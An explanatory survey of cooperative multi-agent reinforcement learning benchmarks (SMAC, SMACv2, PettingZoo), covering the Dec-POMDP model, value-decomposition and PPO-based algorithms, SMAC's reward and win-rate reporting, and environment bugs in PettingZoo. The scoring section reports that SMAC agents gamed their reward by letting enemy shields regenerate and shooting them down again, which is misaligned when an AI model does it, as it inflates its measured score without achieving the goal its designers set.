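# Standard testbeds for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: what SMAC, SMACv2 and PettingZoo measure and where they fall short

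## The cooperative learning problem and the algorithms being compared

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act as a team, and all of them receive the same reward. Possible uses include robot swarms, self-driving cars and traffic signals, but much of the work happens in simulators, where researchers train different algorithms on the same tasks and compare their scores. A testbed is an environment, or set of environments, shared for this purpose. The best known include the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights small battles in a video game, its successor SMACv2, and PettingZoo, a software library that puts many environments behind one interface. To interpret a score on any of them, readers need to know what problem the agents face and how the few algorithms that appear in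 most comparisons work.

### Learning alone

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

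One family of methods learns values. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. Q-learning corrects this estimate after every step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q^{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The target $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the new state, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. Once the estimates are good, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

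Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turns out better than expected. Most are actor-critic methods, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the expected return for comparison with the outcome.

An agent often sees only part of the state, so its current observation may not be enough to act on. For example, a robot that has already searched the kitchen needs to remember having done so. A recurrent policy keeps an internal summary that it updates at every step, while a feed-forward policy responds only to the current observation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, points out that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though they do well when a problem is not really partially observable or when past observations don't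 help. Training both kinds on one task is therefore an easy way to check whether the task needs memory.

### What a team adds

Training a team as one agent that chooses everyone's action at once is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten actions each, five agents have 100,000 joint actions and ten agents have ten billion.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that the centralised approach failed even on fairly simple two-agent tasks, so size is not the only obstacle. It failed because one agent became "lazy". Their example is a two-player soccer team that learns from the number of goals. If one player has become the better scorer, the weaker player's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

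The opposite approach lets each agent learn for itself and treat its teammates as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the teammates are learning too. An action that worked well when a teammate always went left may work badly once the teammate behaves differently. Because the team shares one reward, an agent can also be rewarded for something it did not cause. If one robot finds a missing person while another spins in a corridor, both get the reward, and the second robot raises its estimate of the value of spinning. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious. Working out which agent's actions produced a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem.

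### The Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it by nine parts, which one can write as the tuple

$$(I,\ S,\ \{A_i\},\ T,\ R,\ \{\Omega_i\},\ O,\ H,\ \gamma)$$

Suppose two robots search a building of four rooms for an injured person, and it takes both of them to carry the person out.

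- $I$ is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- $S$ is the set of states. A state records which room each robot is in and where the person lies, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ possibilities. The model also needs a probability for each starting state.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to robot $i$: go through a door, stay, or lift. One action from each robot makes a joint action.
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. If a door jams one time in ten, this is where that fact goes.
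- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team: say 10 when both robots lift in the right room, and $-1$ for any other step.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations robot $i$ can receive, such as "kitchen, nobody here".
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations. In smoke, a robot in the right room might miss the person one time in five.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the batteries run out.
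- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Researchers normally use either a horizon or a discount, seldom both.

A solution is a joint policy made up of one local policy per robot. Each local policy chooses the robot's next action from its own history of actions and observations. Suppose robot A finds the person in the cellar. Robot B is upstairs and can't see this, and A can't report it unless the designer has added radio messages to the actions and observations. B has to act on what it has seen itself and on what A is likely to be doing. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* that a single agent that can't see the full state must remember what it has observed, while a team member must also predict the others.

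This makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that it is NEXP-complete with two or more agents and a finite horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" can be checked in exponential time, given the right evidence, and a NEXP-complete problem is one in this class that is as hard as any other in it. It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in time polynomial in the problem's size. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, but this would be wrong if every problem in NEXP could be solved in exponential time, which nobody has ruled out. The problem is easier with one agent. It is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, when the agent sees the whole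 state, and PSPACE-complete when it does not.

Their proof uses a puzzle about covering a huge square floor with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. They build a Dec-POMDP in which each of two agents sees the address of one square, but not the other agent's, and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to a single correct tiling. The agents are sure to avoid this penalty only if both policies contain the same complete, correct tiling, so finding the best joint policy amounts to solving the puzzle.

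If each of two robots has two actions and two possible observations, it can face 1,023 observation histories over ten steps. A policy assigns an action to each history, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies per robot and $2^{2046}$ joint policies, a number with 616 digits.

All of this concerns the worst case. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) caution that worst-case hardness need not carry over to a particular benchmark. Researchers can write almost any team task, even an easy one, as a Dec-POMDP, so readers can infer little from the label alone about what a task requires.

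### Training together, acting apart

Researchers train neural networks to find approximate solutions to these problems, usually through centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, and often the true state as well. After training, each agent's policy must act on that agent's observations alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as more a design principle than an algorithm, and Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally.

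Training one central controller and splitting it up afterwards generally doesn't work, because the action it chooses for robot B may depend on what robot A has just seen, which B will not know. Amato counts the possible policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each, over a history of ten steps. There are about $10^{23{,}517{,}968}$ decentralised joint policies. The number of centralised ones, written as a power of ten, has an exponent with 29 digits, so nearly all of them have no decentralised equivalent.

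Parameter sharing is the simplest use of central training. All agents run copies of one neural network, which is trained on the experience of all of them. They can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add an agent number to the input so that the network can learn separate roles. Sunehag and colleagues also saw parameter sharing as a way to reduce the lazy-agent problem. It is most common in homogeneous teams, whose members have the same observation and action spaces and the same abilities. Amato counts any method with parameter sharing as CTDE, even one with "independent" in its name, because the agents must pool their experience to train the network.

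### Five algorithms

**Independent Q-learning (IQL)** gives each agent its own Q-learning rule, with the agent's history $h_i$ in place of the state:

$$y_i = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b), \qquad Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i,a_i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,y_i$$

The formula uses the team reward $r$ but has no term for the teammates, so IQL is affected by both the changing environment and the spurious rewards, and it may never converge. It is very simple, however, and Amato notes that it can still perform well. Most comparisons include it as a minimum baseline.

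**Value decomposition networks (VDN)**, the method that Sunehag and colleagues introduced, assume that the value of a joint action is a sum of individual values:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training compares the sum with the team reward and passes the error back through the sum to every agent's network, so each agent learns its share without an individual reward. To act, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. Those choices together maximise the sum, so the team needs no coordinator. On two-player maze tasks in which each agent saw only a small patch of the map, Sunehag and colleagues found that this method did much better than centralised or independent learning.

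A sum leaves out a lot, however. Suppose both robots have reached the injured person, and each can lift or wait:

| | Robot B lifts | Robot B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot A waits** | 0 | 0 |

For a sum to match this table, A's value for lifting plus B's value for lifting must be 10, and the other three pairs must each add up to 0. The two cells on the main diagonal (both lift, both wait) total 10 and together include each of the four individual values once. The other two cells also include each value once but total 0, so no choice of individual values can match the table. If all four cells come up equally often in training, the closest a sum can get is 7.5 for lifting together, 2.5 for each mismatch and $-2.5$ for waiting together. These values are far from the true ones, but lifting together still has the highest, so VDN would act correctly here.

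**QMIX** loosens the assumption. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that decentralised action doesn't require a sum. It is enough that the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Under this condition, the agents' separate best choices still make up the team's best choice. QMIX combines the individual values with a "mixing network", whose non-negative weights enforce the condition. Other small networks compute those weights from the true state, so QMIX uses central information in a way that VDN does not. The mixing network is not needed after training. QMIX can represent the lifting table if each robot's value is 10 for lifting and 0 for waiting, and the mixing function returns the smaller of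 the two robots' values.

QMIX cannot represent cases where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. Suppose the task is changed so that the robots must push the same one of two doors, with a reward of 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If robot A values "left" at least as highly as "right", then when B pushes right, QMIX's condition makes the team value of (left, right) at least as high as that of (right, right), which would mean that 0 is at least 10. If A prefers "right", the same contradiction appears when B pushes left. The team might still get the full reward by always pushing the left door.

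The two tables also matter for testbeds, because a benchmark can show the benefit of QMIX's richer mixing only if it contains situations where errors from summing the agents' values lead to bad actions. Rashid and colleagues presented SMAC in the same article, partly to evaluate QMIX.

**Independent PPO (IPPO)** and **multi-agent PPO (MAPPO)** belong to the actor-critic family. Both extend proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that keeps each change to the policy small. Let $A$ be the advantage, the amount by which an action beat the critic's expectation, and let $\rho_i$ be the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each actor then maximises

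$$\min\left(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that did well gains nothing further once it has become 20 per cent more probable, so one lucky episode can't overturn the policy.

IPPO and MAPPO differ in their critics. In IPPO, the critic estimates the return from one agent's own history, $V_i(h_i)$. In MAPPO, a centralised critic estimates it from information about the whole team, such as the joint history $V(\mathbf{h})$ or the true state $V(s)$. Both methods use only the actors after training. Standard implementations of IPPO share parameters between agents, which makes IPPO a CTDE method under Amato's definition.

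Giving a critic more central information does not always help. Amato argues that a critic which uses the state and ignores the history is unsound under partial observability, and illustrates this with a textbook problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agents can listen for the tiger, but what they hear is unreliable, so they should listen several times before opening a door. A state-based critic assigns one value to "tiger left" and one to "tiger right", regardless of what the agents have heard. These values do not reflect the benefit of listening, so the agents learn to open a door by guesswork. Such critics can still work well on tasks that are nearly fully observable, and Amato gives SMAC as an example. A method with this flaw could therefore score well on SMAC.

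### One number for the whole team

Because all agents on a team share the same reward, expected return is enough to rank any two teams on a task, or win rate if the task is a battle. When agents have separate rewards, a change may help one and hurt another, so any ranking depends on whose gains count. The Dec-POMDP avoids this problem by excluding cooperation between agents whose interests differ, which requires other tests.

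A single number for the whole team also doesn't show how much each agent contributed. A soccer team with two good scorers can finish with the same number of goals as a team in which one player has learned never to shoot.

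## How SMAC is built and what its win rate records

Before 2019, researchers comparing algorithms such as VDN and QMIX had no standard set of tasks. Most wrote a one-off toy problem for each new article, according to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), and some of these problems were too simple or suited the proposed algorithm too well. Single-agent learning already had shared tests, including Atari video games and simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, and the paper credits them with much of that field's progress. Multi-agent researchers shared a few environments, but in one of them, a simplified soccer game called Keepaway, most players need to coordinate very little. Samvelyan and colleagues built SMAC as a similar shared test for teams of agents, with harder tasks.

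SMAC takes its battles from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and send armies against each other. It keeps only the control of individual soldiers, or units, in a fight, which players call micromanagement. Each unit has its own learning agent that sees only its surroundings, whereas in the normal game one player commands the whole army. The designers did not intend SMAC to produce agents for the full game.

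### One battle, step by step

On the smallest map, 3m, three Marines (human infantry) fight three Marines. At each time step an agent receives a list of numbers, 30 of them on this map according to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The description of SMAC by Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, accounts for all 30:

- four show whether the unit can move north, south, east or west;
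- five describe each enemy: whether the agent can attack it, its distance, its two relative coordinates and its health;
- five describe each teammate: a 1 if it is visible, then distance, coordinates and health;
- one gives the agent's own health.

Armies with shields or with several types of unit need extra entries.

An agent's sight range is 9 distance units. If another unit is farther away than that or dead, all its entries in the agent's observation are zero, so an agent cannot tell a dead teammate from a distant one. During training, the learning algorithm can also use the global state, which contains the position and health of every unit on the map. The global state also includes each allied unit's cooldown (the time before its weapon can fire again), which is not in the agents' own observations.

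The agent then chooses to move in one of four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy. A dead agent can only do nothing. In total there are six actions plus one for each enemy, so the number ranges from 7 on a map with one enemy to 70 on a map with 64. Medivacs, which are healers, choose a teammate to heal instead of an enemy to attack.

Agents can attack only within a shooting range of 6, so they can see an enemy before they can fire at it. SMAC supplies a mask listing the actions available to each agent at that moment and halts with an error if an agent picks any other, so agents don't have to learn that they can't shoot a distant enemy. Idle units in StarCraft II return fire automatically, but Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning team, which has to learn to shoot back, and left it on for the opponent.

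The opponent is the game's built-in AI, which follows hand-written rules and does not learn. Its difficulty is fixed at "very difficult", and it begins each episode by sending its units to attack the team. The episode ends when either army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. SMAC then kills any survivors and brings all units back in their original places with full health. This is much quicker than restarting the game, and it makes successive battles begin almost identically.

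After each step the whole team receives one reward. In the default setting it is the number of health and shield points the enemies have just lost, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning the battle. SMAC rescales these amounts so that a perfect episode yields about 20. Let $D$ be the total damage, $K$ the number of kills, and $W$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The return is then

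$$20 \times \frac{D + 10K + 200W}{D_{\max} + 10K_{\max} + 200}$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the enemies' combined health and shields and $K_{\max}$ is their number. There is also a sparse option that pays $+1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and nothing in between. The default helps beginners, since a team that loses every battle can still learn that hitting enemies is worthwhile.

The weight of winning in this formula varies widely between maps. A Marine has 45 health points, so on 3m the denominator is $135 + 30 + 200 = 365$ and the win bonus makes up 55 per cent of it. When two Colossi (large walking machines) face 64 Zerglings (small, fast melee units with 35 health points each), the denominator is 3,080 and the bonus makes up about 6 per cent.

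### The maps

Map names describe the armies, so 5m_vs_6m is five Marines against six. The number of maps depends on the version. Samvelyan and colleagues listed 22 in February 2019, and their revised article of December 2019 has a selection of 14. The list included with the code has 23 because it adds 1c3s5z, a battle between two identical mixed armies, to the original 22. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* gives time limits for all 23.

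In symmetric maps both sides have the same army. The basic skill on these maps is focus fire, in which several units attack one enemy until it dies, so that it stops shooting sooner. The units also need to avoid overkill, which is firing more shots at an enemy than are needed to kill it. A Marine does 6 points of damage per shot, so eight shots kill another Marine. If all 25 Marines on the 25m map fire at the same target, 17 of the shots are wasted. The team would do better to split into groups of about eight, but the agents cannot communicate, and each has to choose its target from what it sees. This may be why 25m proved so much harder than 8m, where QMIX agents learned to form a line first and then fire together.

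Asymmetric maps give the opponent more units. The team has to focus fire and get into position before the enemy arrives, and the QMIX agents seldom managed both. The relative sizes of the armies matter more than the absolute ones. For example, 10m_vs_11m was easier than 5m_vs_6m. Some symmetric and asymmetric maps also mix unit types, so sturdier units have to protect vulnerable ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues designed each micro-trick map around a particular manoeuvre. On 2m_vs_1z, two Marines take turns shooting at a Zealot, a strong close-combat fighter, so that it keeps turning from one to the other. On so_many_banelings, seven Zealots face 32 Banelings, which run at a target and explode. The Zealots must spread out so that each explosion hits as few of them as possible.

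The table shows a few of the maps, with time limits from D4MARL. The last column is the median test win rate that Samvelyan and colleagues obtained in February 2019 from 12 QMIX training runs of 10 million steps each.

| Map | Team | Opponent | Time limit (steps) | QMIX median win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 Marines | 3 Marines | 60 | 100% |
| 25m | 25 Marines | 25 Marines | 150 | 72% |
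| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70 | 58% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 180 | 4% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 250 | 31% |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 400 | 0% |

On 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fight five Zealots, which attack only at close range. If the Stalkers stand still, the Zealots reach them and win. The solution is kiting, in which a Stalker fires, walks away while its weapon recovers, then fires again, leading the Zealots around the map without letting them catch up. An agent does not observe its own weapon cooldown, so remembering when it last fired helps it time these moves.

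QMIX learned to kite three Zealots in nearly every run and four in most, but against five its final win rates ranged from 8 to 70 per cent. Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that the length of the battle is the cause. A good retreat early on may help only much later, which makes it hard for the algorithm to connect the retreat with its benefit. SMAClite, a copy of SMAC by Michalski and colleagues that runs without StarCraft II, simulates half a second of play for each action, and at that rate the limit of 250 steps is about two minutes.

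They also tested whether memory helps, by training QMIX with feed-forward networks on three easier maps. The median win rate fell from 100 to 85 per cent with three Stalkers against three Zealots, and from 100 to 10 per cent with two Stalkers against a Spine Crawler, a stationary defensive structure. It stayed at 100 per cent on so_many_banelings. These are only three maps, but they suggest that the need for memory differs widely within SMAC.

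On the corridor map, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings. In the open, the Zerglings surround and kill the Zealots, but if the Zealots block a narrow passage together, only a few Zerglings can attack at a time. None of the three algorithms that Samvelyan and colleagues tried learned this reliably, partly because of the reward. A team that rushes forward and kills 12 Zerglings before dying collects a return of about 8.4 out of 20, whereas walking to the passage earns nothing until the fight begins. The agents learned to attack immediately instead. To discover the better plan, several agents have to try the passage in the same episode, which rarely happens under random exploration.

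Samvelyan and colleagues called a map easy if QMIX's median win rate passed 95 per cent within the 10 million steps, hard if QMIX made progress without solving it, and super hard if it made almost none. The labels are still used, though they describe one algorithm trained for a fixed number of steps. They also vary somewhat between papers. MMM, a battle between mixed human armies, is labelled easy in the original article and hard in D4MARL's list.

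### The original advice on reporting, and PyMARL

Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers to report the test win rate. In their February 2019 experiments, they paused training every 20,000 steps and ran 24 battles with exploration switched off, so every agent took the action it rated highest. The win rate is the share of these battles in which the team killed all the enemies within the time limit. They recommended plotting it against the number of training steps, which also shows how fast an algorithm learns.

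A win rate measured over 24 battles can change only in steps of about 4 percentage points, and for a team that truly wins half its battles, it has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The December 2019 revision uses 32 battles, which lowers the standard deviation to about 9 points.

Differences between training runs are larger still. On 25m one run of QMIX ended with a win rate of 0 and another with 100 per cent. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore advised repeating each experiment, "more than 10" times in the February version and five times in the December revision, and reporting the median with the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. They preferred the median to the mean because outliers affect it less. But the median can hide occasional success. On corridor QMIX's median was 0, although its best run won 75 per cent of its battles.

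SMAC's rules fix the map files, the game mechanics, the time limits and the difficulty of the opponent. During testing, each agent must act only on its own history. Researchers may still add or remove features of the observations and adjust the reward, though Samvelyan and colleagues discourage tuning the reward for each map. Two papers can therefore follow the rules while their agents see different things, so comparing their win rates is fair only if both report these settings. Samvelyan and colleagues also asked researchers to report the number of training steps and suggested reporting the computing resources. SMAC can save replays so others can watch how a team plays.

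"The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" also introduced PyMARL, a Python framework meant to make comparisons easier. It came with IQL, VDN, QMIX and the actor-critic method COMA, which has a centralised critic. Because the algorithms shared code for playing battles, storing experience and building networks, a difference in score was more likely to come from the learning rule. A run of 10 million steps took roughly 18 hours on one graphics card of the time.

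*The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that the original PyMARL worked only with SMAC, shared all parameters between agents and always used a recurrent network. Scores for "independent" Q-learning in the original PyMARL therefore come from agents that all use the same network. The extended version lets researchers turn parameter sharing off and adds algorithms including IPPO and MAPPO.

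An early version of PyMARL updated the networks once every eight episodes and a later one after every episode, so the later version gives QMIX eight times as many updates for the same number of battles. According to the instructions in WhiRL's *SMAC*, the code repository of the Oxford laboratory behind the benchmark, performance is also not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II. The original results come from version 4.6.2, not the later 4.10. Scores copied from an older article into a new table may therefore come from a slightly different test.

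It would be a more serious problem if the results depended on obscure details of the game, which is closed-source. Michalski and colleagues found some evidence that they don't. They rebuilt SMAC with a simpler model of movement, trained nine algorithms on it and found returns similar to those in the original and the same ranking of algorithms. Training in their copy also improved agents' performance in the original SMAC.

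### What counts as a good score

A win rate and a return can give different impressions of the same team, as in 3s_vs_5z. Each of the five Zealots has 100 health and 50 shield points, so the denominator used to scale the return is $750 + 50 + 200 = 1{,}000$, where the three terms are for damage, kills and winning. A team that kills four Zealots and then loses to the fifth in every battle earns an average return of at least 12.8 out of 20, with a win rate of zero.

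Shields make the gap wider because they grow back when a unit has not taken damage for a while. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that SMAC agents learned to let the enemies' shields recover and then shoot them down again for more reward. On 3s_vs_5z, shooting down 50 points of recovered shield would add 1 to the return, so 200 points would be worth as much as the win bonus. The designers later patched the exploit, though Michalski and colleagues still warned in 2023 that regeneration can push returns above 20.

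This is a good reason to prefer the win rate, but *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the return is the better measure when the two disagree, because the algorithms are meant to maximise return. Its new algorithm had a slightly higher return than QMIX and about the same win rate on SMACv2, which inherits SMAC's reward. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well algorithms optimise a given reward. But the damage points are only there to guide learning, and Samvelyan and colleagues state that the goal on every map is to maximise the win rate. A higher return without more wins is therefore weak evidence of a better team.

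The win rate counts a battle in which one badly wounded Marine survives the same as one in which the team loses nobody. It also measures only how one trained team performs on one map, against one scripted opponent, under the conditions the team trained in. A team that wins every battle on 3m has learned to beat three Marines that start in nearly the same places each time and always follow the same rules.

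*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about maps. When agents train on a single task, return and win rate tend to rise together because the agents learn to defeat one fixed combination of units from nearly identical starting positions. Agents trained on several tasks at once can get a high win rate by specialising in some and failing at others.

A win also doesn't show how the team won. The agents may have watched each other and the enemy closely, or they may have memorised moves that happen to work against this opponent. On some maps, later researchers won battles with policies that ignored almost everything the agents saw. The win rate also doesn't measure whether the agents could fight beside teammates they had not trained with, since all of them learned together, usually as copies of one network.

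## PettingZoo: a shared interface and the environments bundled with it

PettingZoo's shared interface is a set of Python commands that learning code uses to start an episode, receive observations and submit actions. The library also includes environments ranging from chess to a game of moving pistons. It has no overall score across them, so a claim of good results "on PettingZoo" means little unless the researcher names the environment.

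PettingZoo was modeled on Gym, an OpenAI library that became the standard interface for single-agent learning. In Gym, one command resets the environment, and another takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag for the end of the episode. An algorithm written for these commands can train on any environment that supports them. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, counted 669 installable packages that depended on Gym, but only five multi-agent learning libraries with many users. They blamed the lack of a common interface, which forced researchers to rewrite learning code for each new environment.

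### Simultaneous moves and game trees

Most earlier multi-agent interfaces were simple extensions of Gym. In RLlib, a widely used learning library, the researcher passes in a list of actions, one per agent, and gets back a list of observations and a list of rewards. This matches the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), a model like the Dec-POMDP except that each agent can have its own reward. All agents observe, act and receive rewards at the same time.

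A model in which all agents act at once suits a StarCraft battle but not chess, where the waiting player has to submit a dummy action on every turn. It is also awkward when agents die or appear during an episode, because the lists of actions and observations change length and the learning code has to handle this.

OpenSpiel, DeepMind's library of mostly board and card games, instead represents games as trees, where each branch is a possible move and each path from root to leaf is a complete game. Chance events such as dealing cards are moves by an extra player, which the researcher's code must draw at random and apply. Terry and colleagues found this too complicated for beginners. They also objected that agents receive rewards only at the end of a game under the formal definition, whereas learning algorithms often need them along the way, and that OpenSpiel did not handle continuous actions,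 such as how hard to turn a wheel.

### The Agent Environment Cycle

PettingZoo uses a third model, the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC), in which agents act one at a time. Suppose the game is in state $s$ and it is agent $i$'s turn.

1. Agent $i$ receives an observation, drawn with probabilities $O_i(s,\cdot)$.
2. It chooses an action $a$, and the state changes to $s' = T_i(s,a)$. This change involves no chance.
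3. Every agent may receive a reward. The function $R_j(s,i,a,s',r)$ gives the probability that agent $j$ receives reward $r$ because agent $i$ took action $a$.
4. The function $\nu(s,i,a,k)$ gives the probability that agent $k$ moves next.

An additional "environment" agent handles random events. It takes turns like the others, but its only action is empty, and the state changes at random on its turn. In the card game Uno, for example, a reverse card changes the probabilities in step 4, while the environment agent shuffles the deck on its turn.

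In code, a loop names the next agent. One command returns that agent's observation and the reward it has accumulated since its last turn, and another submits its action. An agent that dies gets one more turn so that the learning code can collect its final reward, and is then removed from the list of active agents. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains PettingZoo, warns in its *AEC API* documentation that the loop can run forever if an environment skips this extra turn.

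Terry and colleagues proved that every POSG has an equivalent AEC game and vice versa. They compare this to a card game in which all players reveal a card at once. The players could instead take turns placing a card face down, after which someone turns all the cards over. The proof similarly replaces each step of a game with $N$ agents by $N+1$ steps. The first $N$ steps store the agents' actions without changing anything else, and in the last step the environment agent carries out all the actions. After $t$ steps of the original game and $t(N+1)$ steps of the AEC version, the state probabilities, the agents' observations and their total rewards are the same in both.

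For the other direction, they add to the state the latest rewards and the name of the agent whose turn it is. All agents then submit actions at every step, but only that agent's action has any effect.

The two models can describe the same games, so the case for the AEC model is practical. One of its promised advantages also depends on how the designer uses it. Terry and colleagues recommend AEC because it attaches each reward to the agent whose move caused it. But when they translate a simultaneous game into AEC, all rewards arrive together in the environment agent's step, so the translation doesn't make credit assignment any easier.

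PettingZoo also has a parallel interface, described in Farama Foundation's *Parallel API*, for tasks in which all agents observe and act at once. It resembles RLlib's interface and is faster with many agents because it needs fewer function calls. It also includes an optional function that returns the global state for methods like QMIX. PettingZoo converts environments between the two interfaces automatically, but an AEC environment can become a parallel one only if it updates once, at the end of each round of turns.

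### Two errors in published environments

Terry and colleagues justified their design by pointing to errors they had found in popular environments. One kind is a race condition, where the result depends on the order in which the program processes the agents.

Suppose Alice and Bob stand on either side of an empty square. Under a simultaneous interface, both observe that the square is empty and choose to step into it. But an ordinary program handles one agent at a time. If Alice comes first in the program's list of agents, she takes the square, and Bob bumps into her because his observation is out of date by the time the program reaches his move. If Bob comes first, he takes the square instead. Agents trained in such an environment adapt to the order of the list as if it were a rule of the game.

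Under AEC, Alice moves, and Bob then receives a new observation that shows her in the square, so he can do something else.

This error occurred in an open-source version of *Cleanup*, a gridworld in which agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. A cleaning beam travels up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty one. In Terry and colleagues' example, two agents fire at a near and a far dirty tile. If the agent listed first clears the near tile, the other agent's beam passes over it and cleans the far one. If the agents' order is swapped, the far tile stays dirty. The programmers had settled collisions between moving agents at random, but not between beams, and the mistake went unnoticed for years. Terry and colleagues do not report how much it affected training.

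The PettingZoo paper argues that an AEC interface rules out this class of error. That is true if the environment carries out each action before the next agent observes. An environment that stores the actions and resolves them at the end of the round, as conversion to the parallel interface requires, still has to break ties correctly. Resolving each move immediately also changes the task, because Bob sees where Alice went before he chooses. Two robots moving at the same moment would not have that information.

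The second case, unlike the first, comes with measurements. In the *pursuit* environment, eight pursuers chase 30 randomly moving evaders on a grid, and each pursuer sees a 7 × 7 area around itself. Pursuers that surround an evader receive a reward of 5 each. The original code checked for captures only after both the pursuers and the evaders had moved. A trapped evader might therefore no longer count as caught, and the evaders' random moves added luck to the rewards. This was hard to notice because the interface returned all rewards together.

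The fix was to swap two lines of code. Terry and colleagues trained agents four times with each order, using Ape-X DQN, a form of deep Q-learning, with parameter sharing. The new order produced a higher total reward every time, by 22 per cent on average. With PPO, the gain was 16 per cent. Swapping the lines also changes which captures earn a reward, so part of the gain may come from the altered rules rather than better hunting.

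Either way, if two papers use different versions of *pursuit*, the same algorithm's scores can differ by 22 per cent. The gains are also unequal, so if Ape-X DQN and PPO had scored the same under the old order, Ape-X DQN would lead by about 5 per cent under the new one.

PettingZoo's own environments have needed many corrections. *Pistonball* used to give extra reward when imprecise physics let the ball slip into the leftmost column. According to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), the maintainers fixed a major error in the pursuers' observations in *pursuit* in January 2021 and partially redesigned the environment in December 2021, after which they described it as "now learnable". To keep results comparable, they add a version number to each environment's name, as in pursuit-v5, and raise it whenever a change might affect learning. A usable result from PettingZoo therefore includes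 the version number as well as the task name. On Farama Foundation's *SISL* page, the maintainers also advise against comparing scores on *pursuit* and its sister tasks with those in the original 2017 article.

### The bundled environments

The library started with 63 environments in six families. About half of the families were older research code that was unmaintained and hard to run. The table shows five of the six. The sixth, MAgent, contains battles and hunts with very large numbers of agents, and it became a separate package in 2022.

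| Family | Contents | Cooperative tasks | Changes by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Multi-player Atari video games | Entombed Cooperative | Still included |
| Butterfly | Graphical games written for PettingZoo | Pistonball, Cooperative Pong, Knights Archers Zombies | Prison and Prospector removed in 2022 |
| Classic | Board and card games | Hanabi | Mahjong, Dou Dizhu, Backgammon and Checkers removed in 2022 |
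| MPE | Particles that move and send messages | Spread, Reference, Speaker Listener | Moved to a separate package, MPE2, in April 2026 |
| SISL | Control tasks from a Stanford laboratory | Pursuit, Multiwalker | Waterworld removed in April 2026 |

Most Atari and Classic games set players against each other, which limits their use for testing teamwork. In the Atari games, all players also see the same screen, so no agent has private information. Hanabi, by contrast, is a cooperative card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own.

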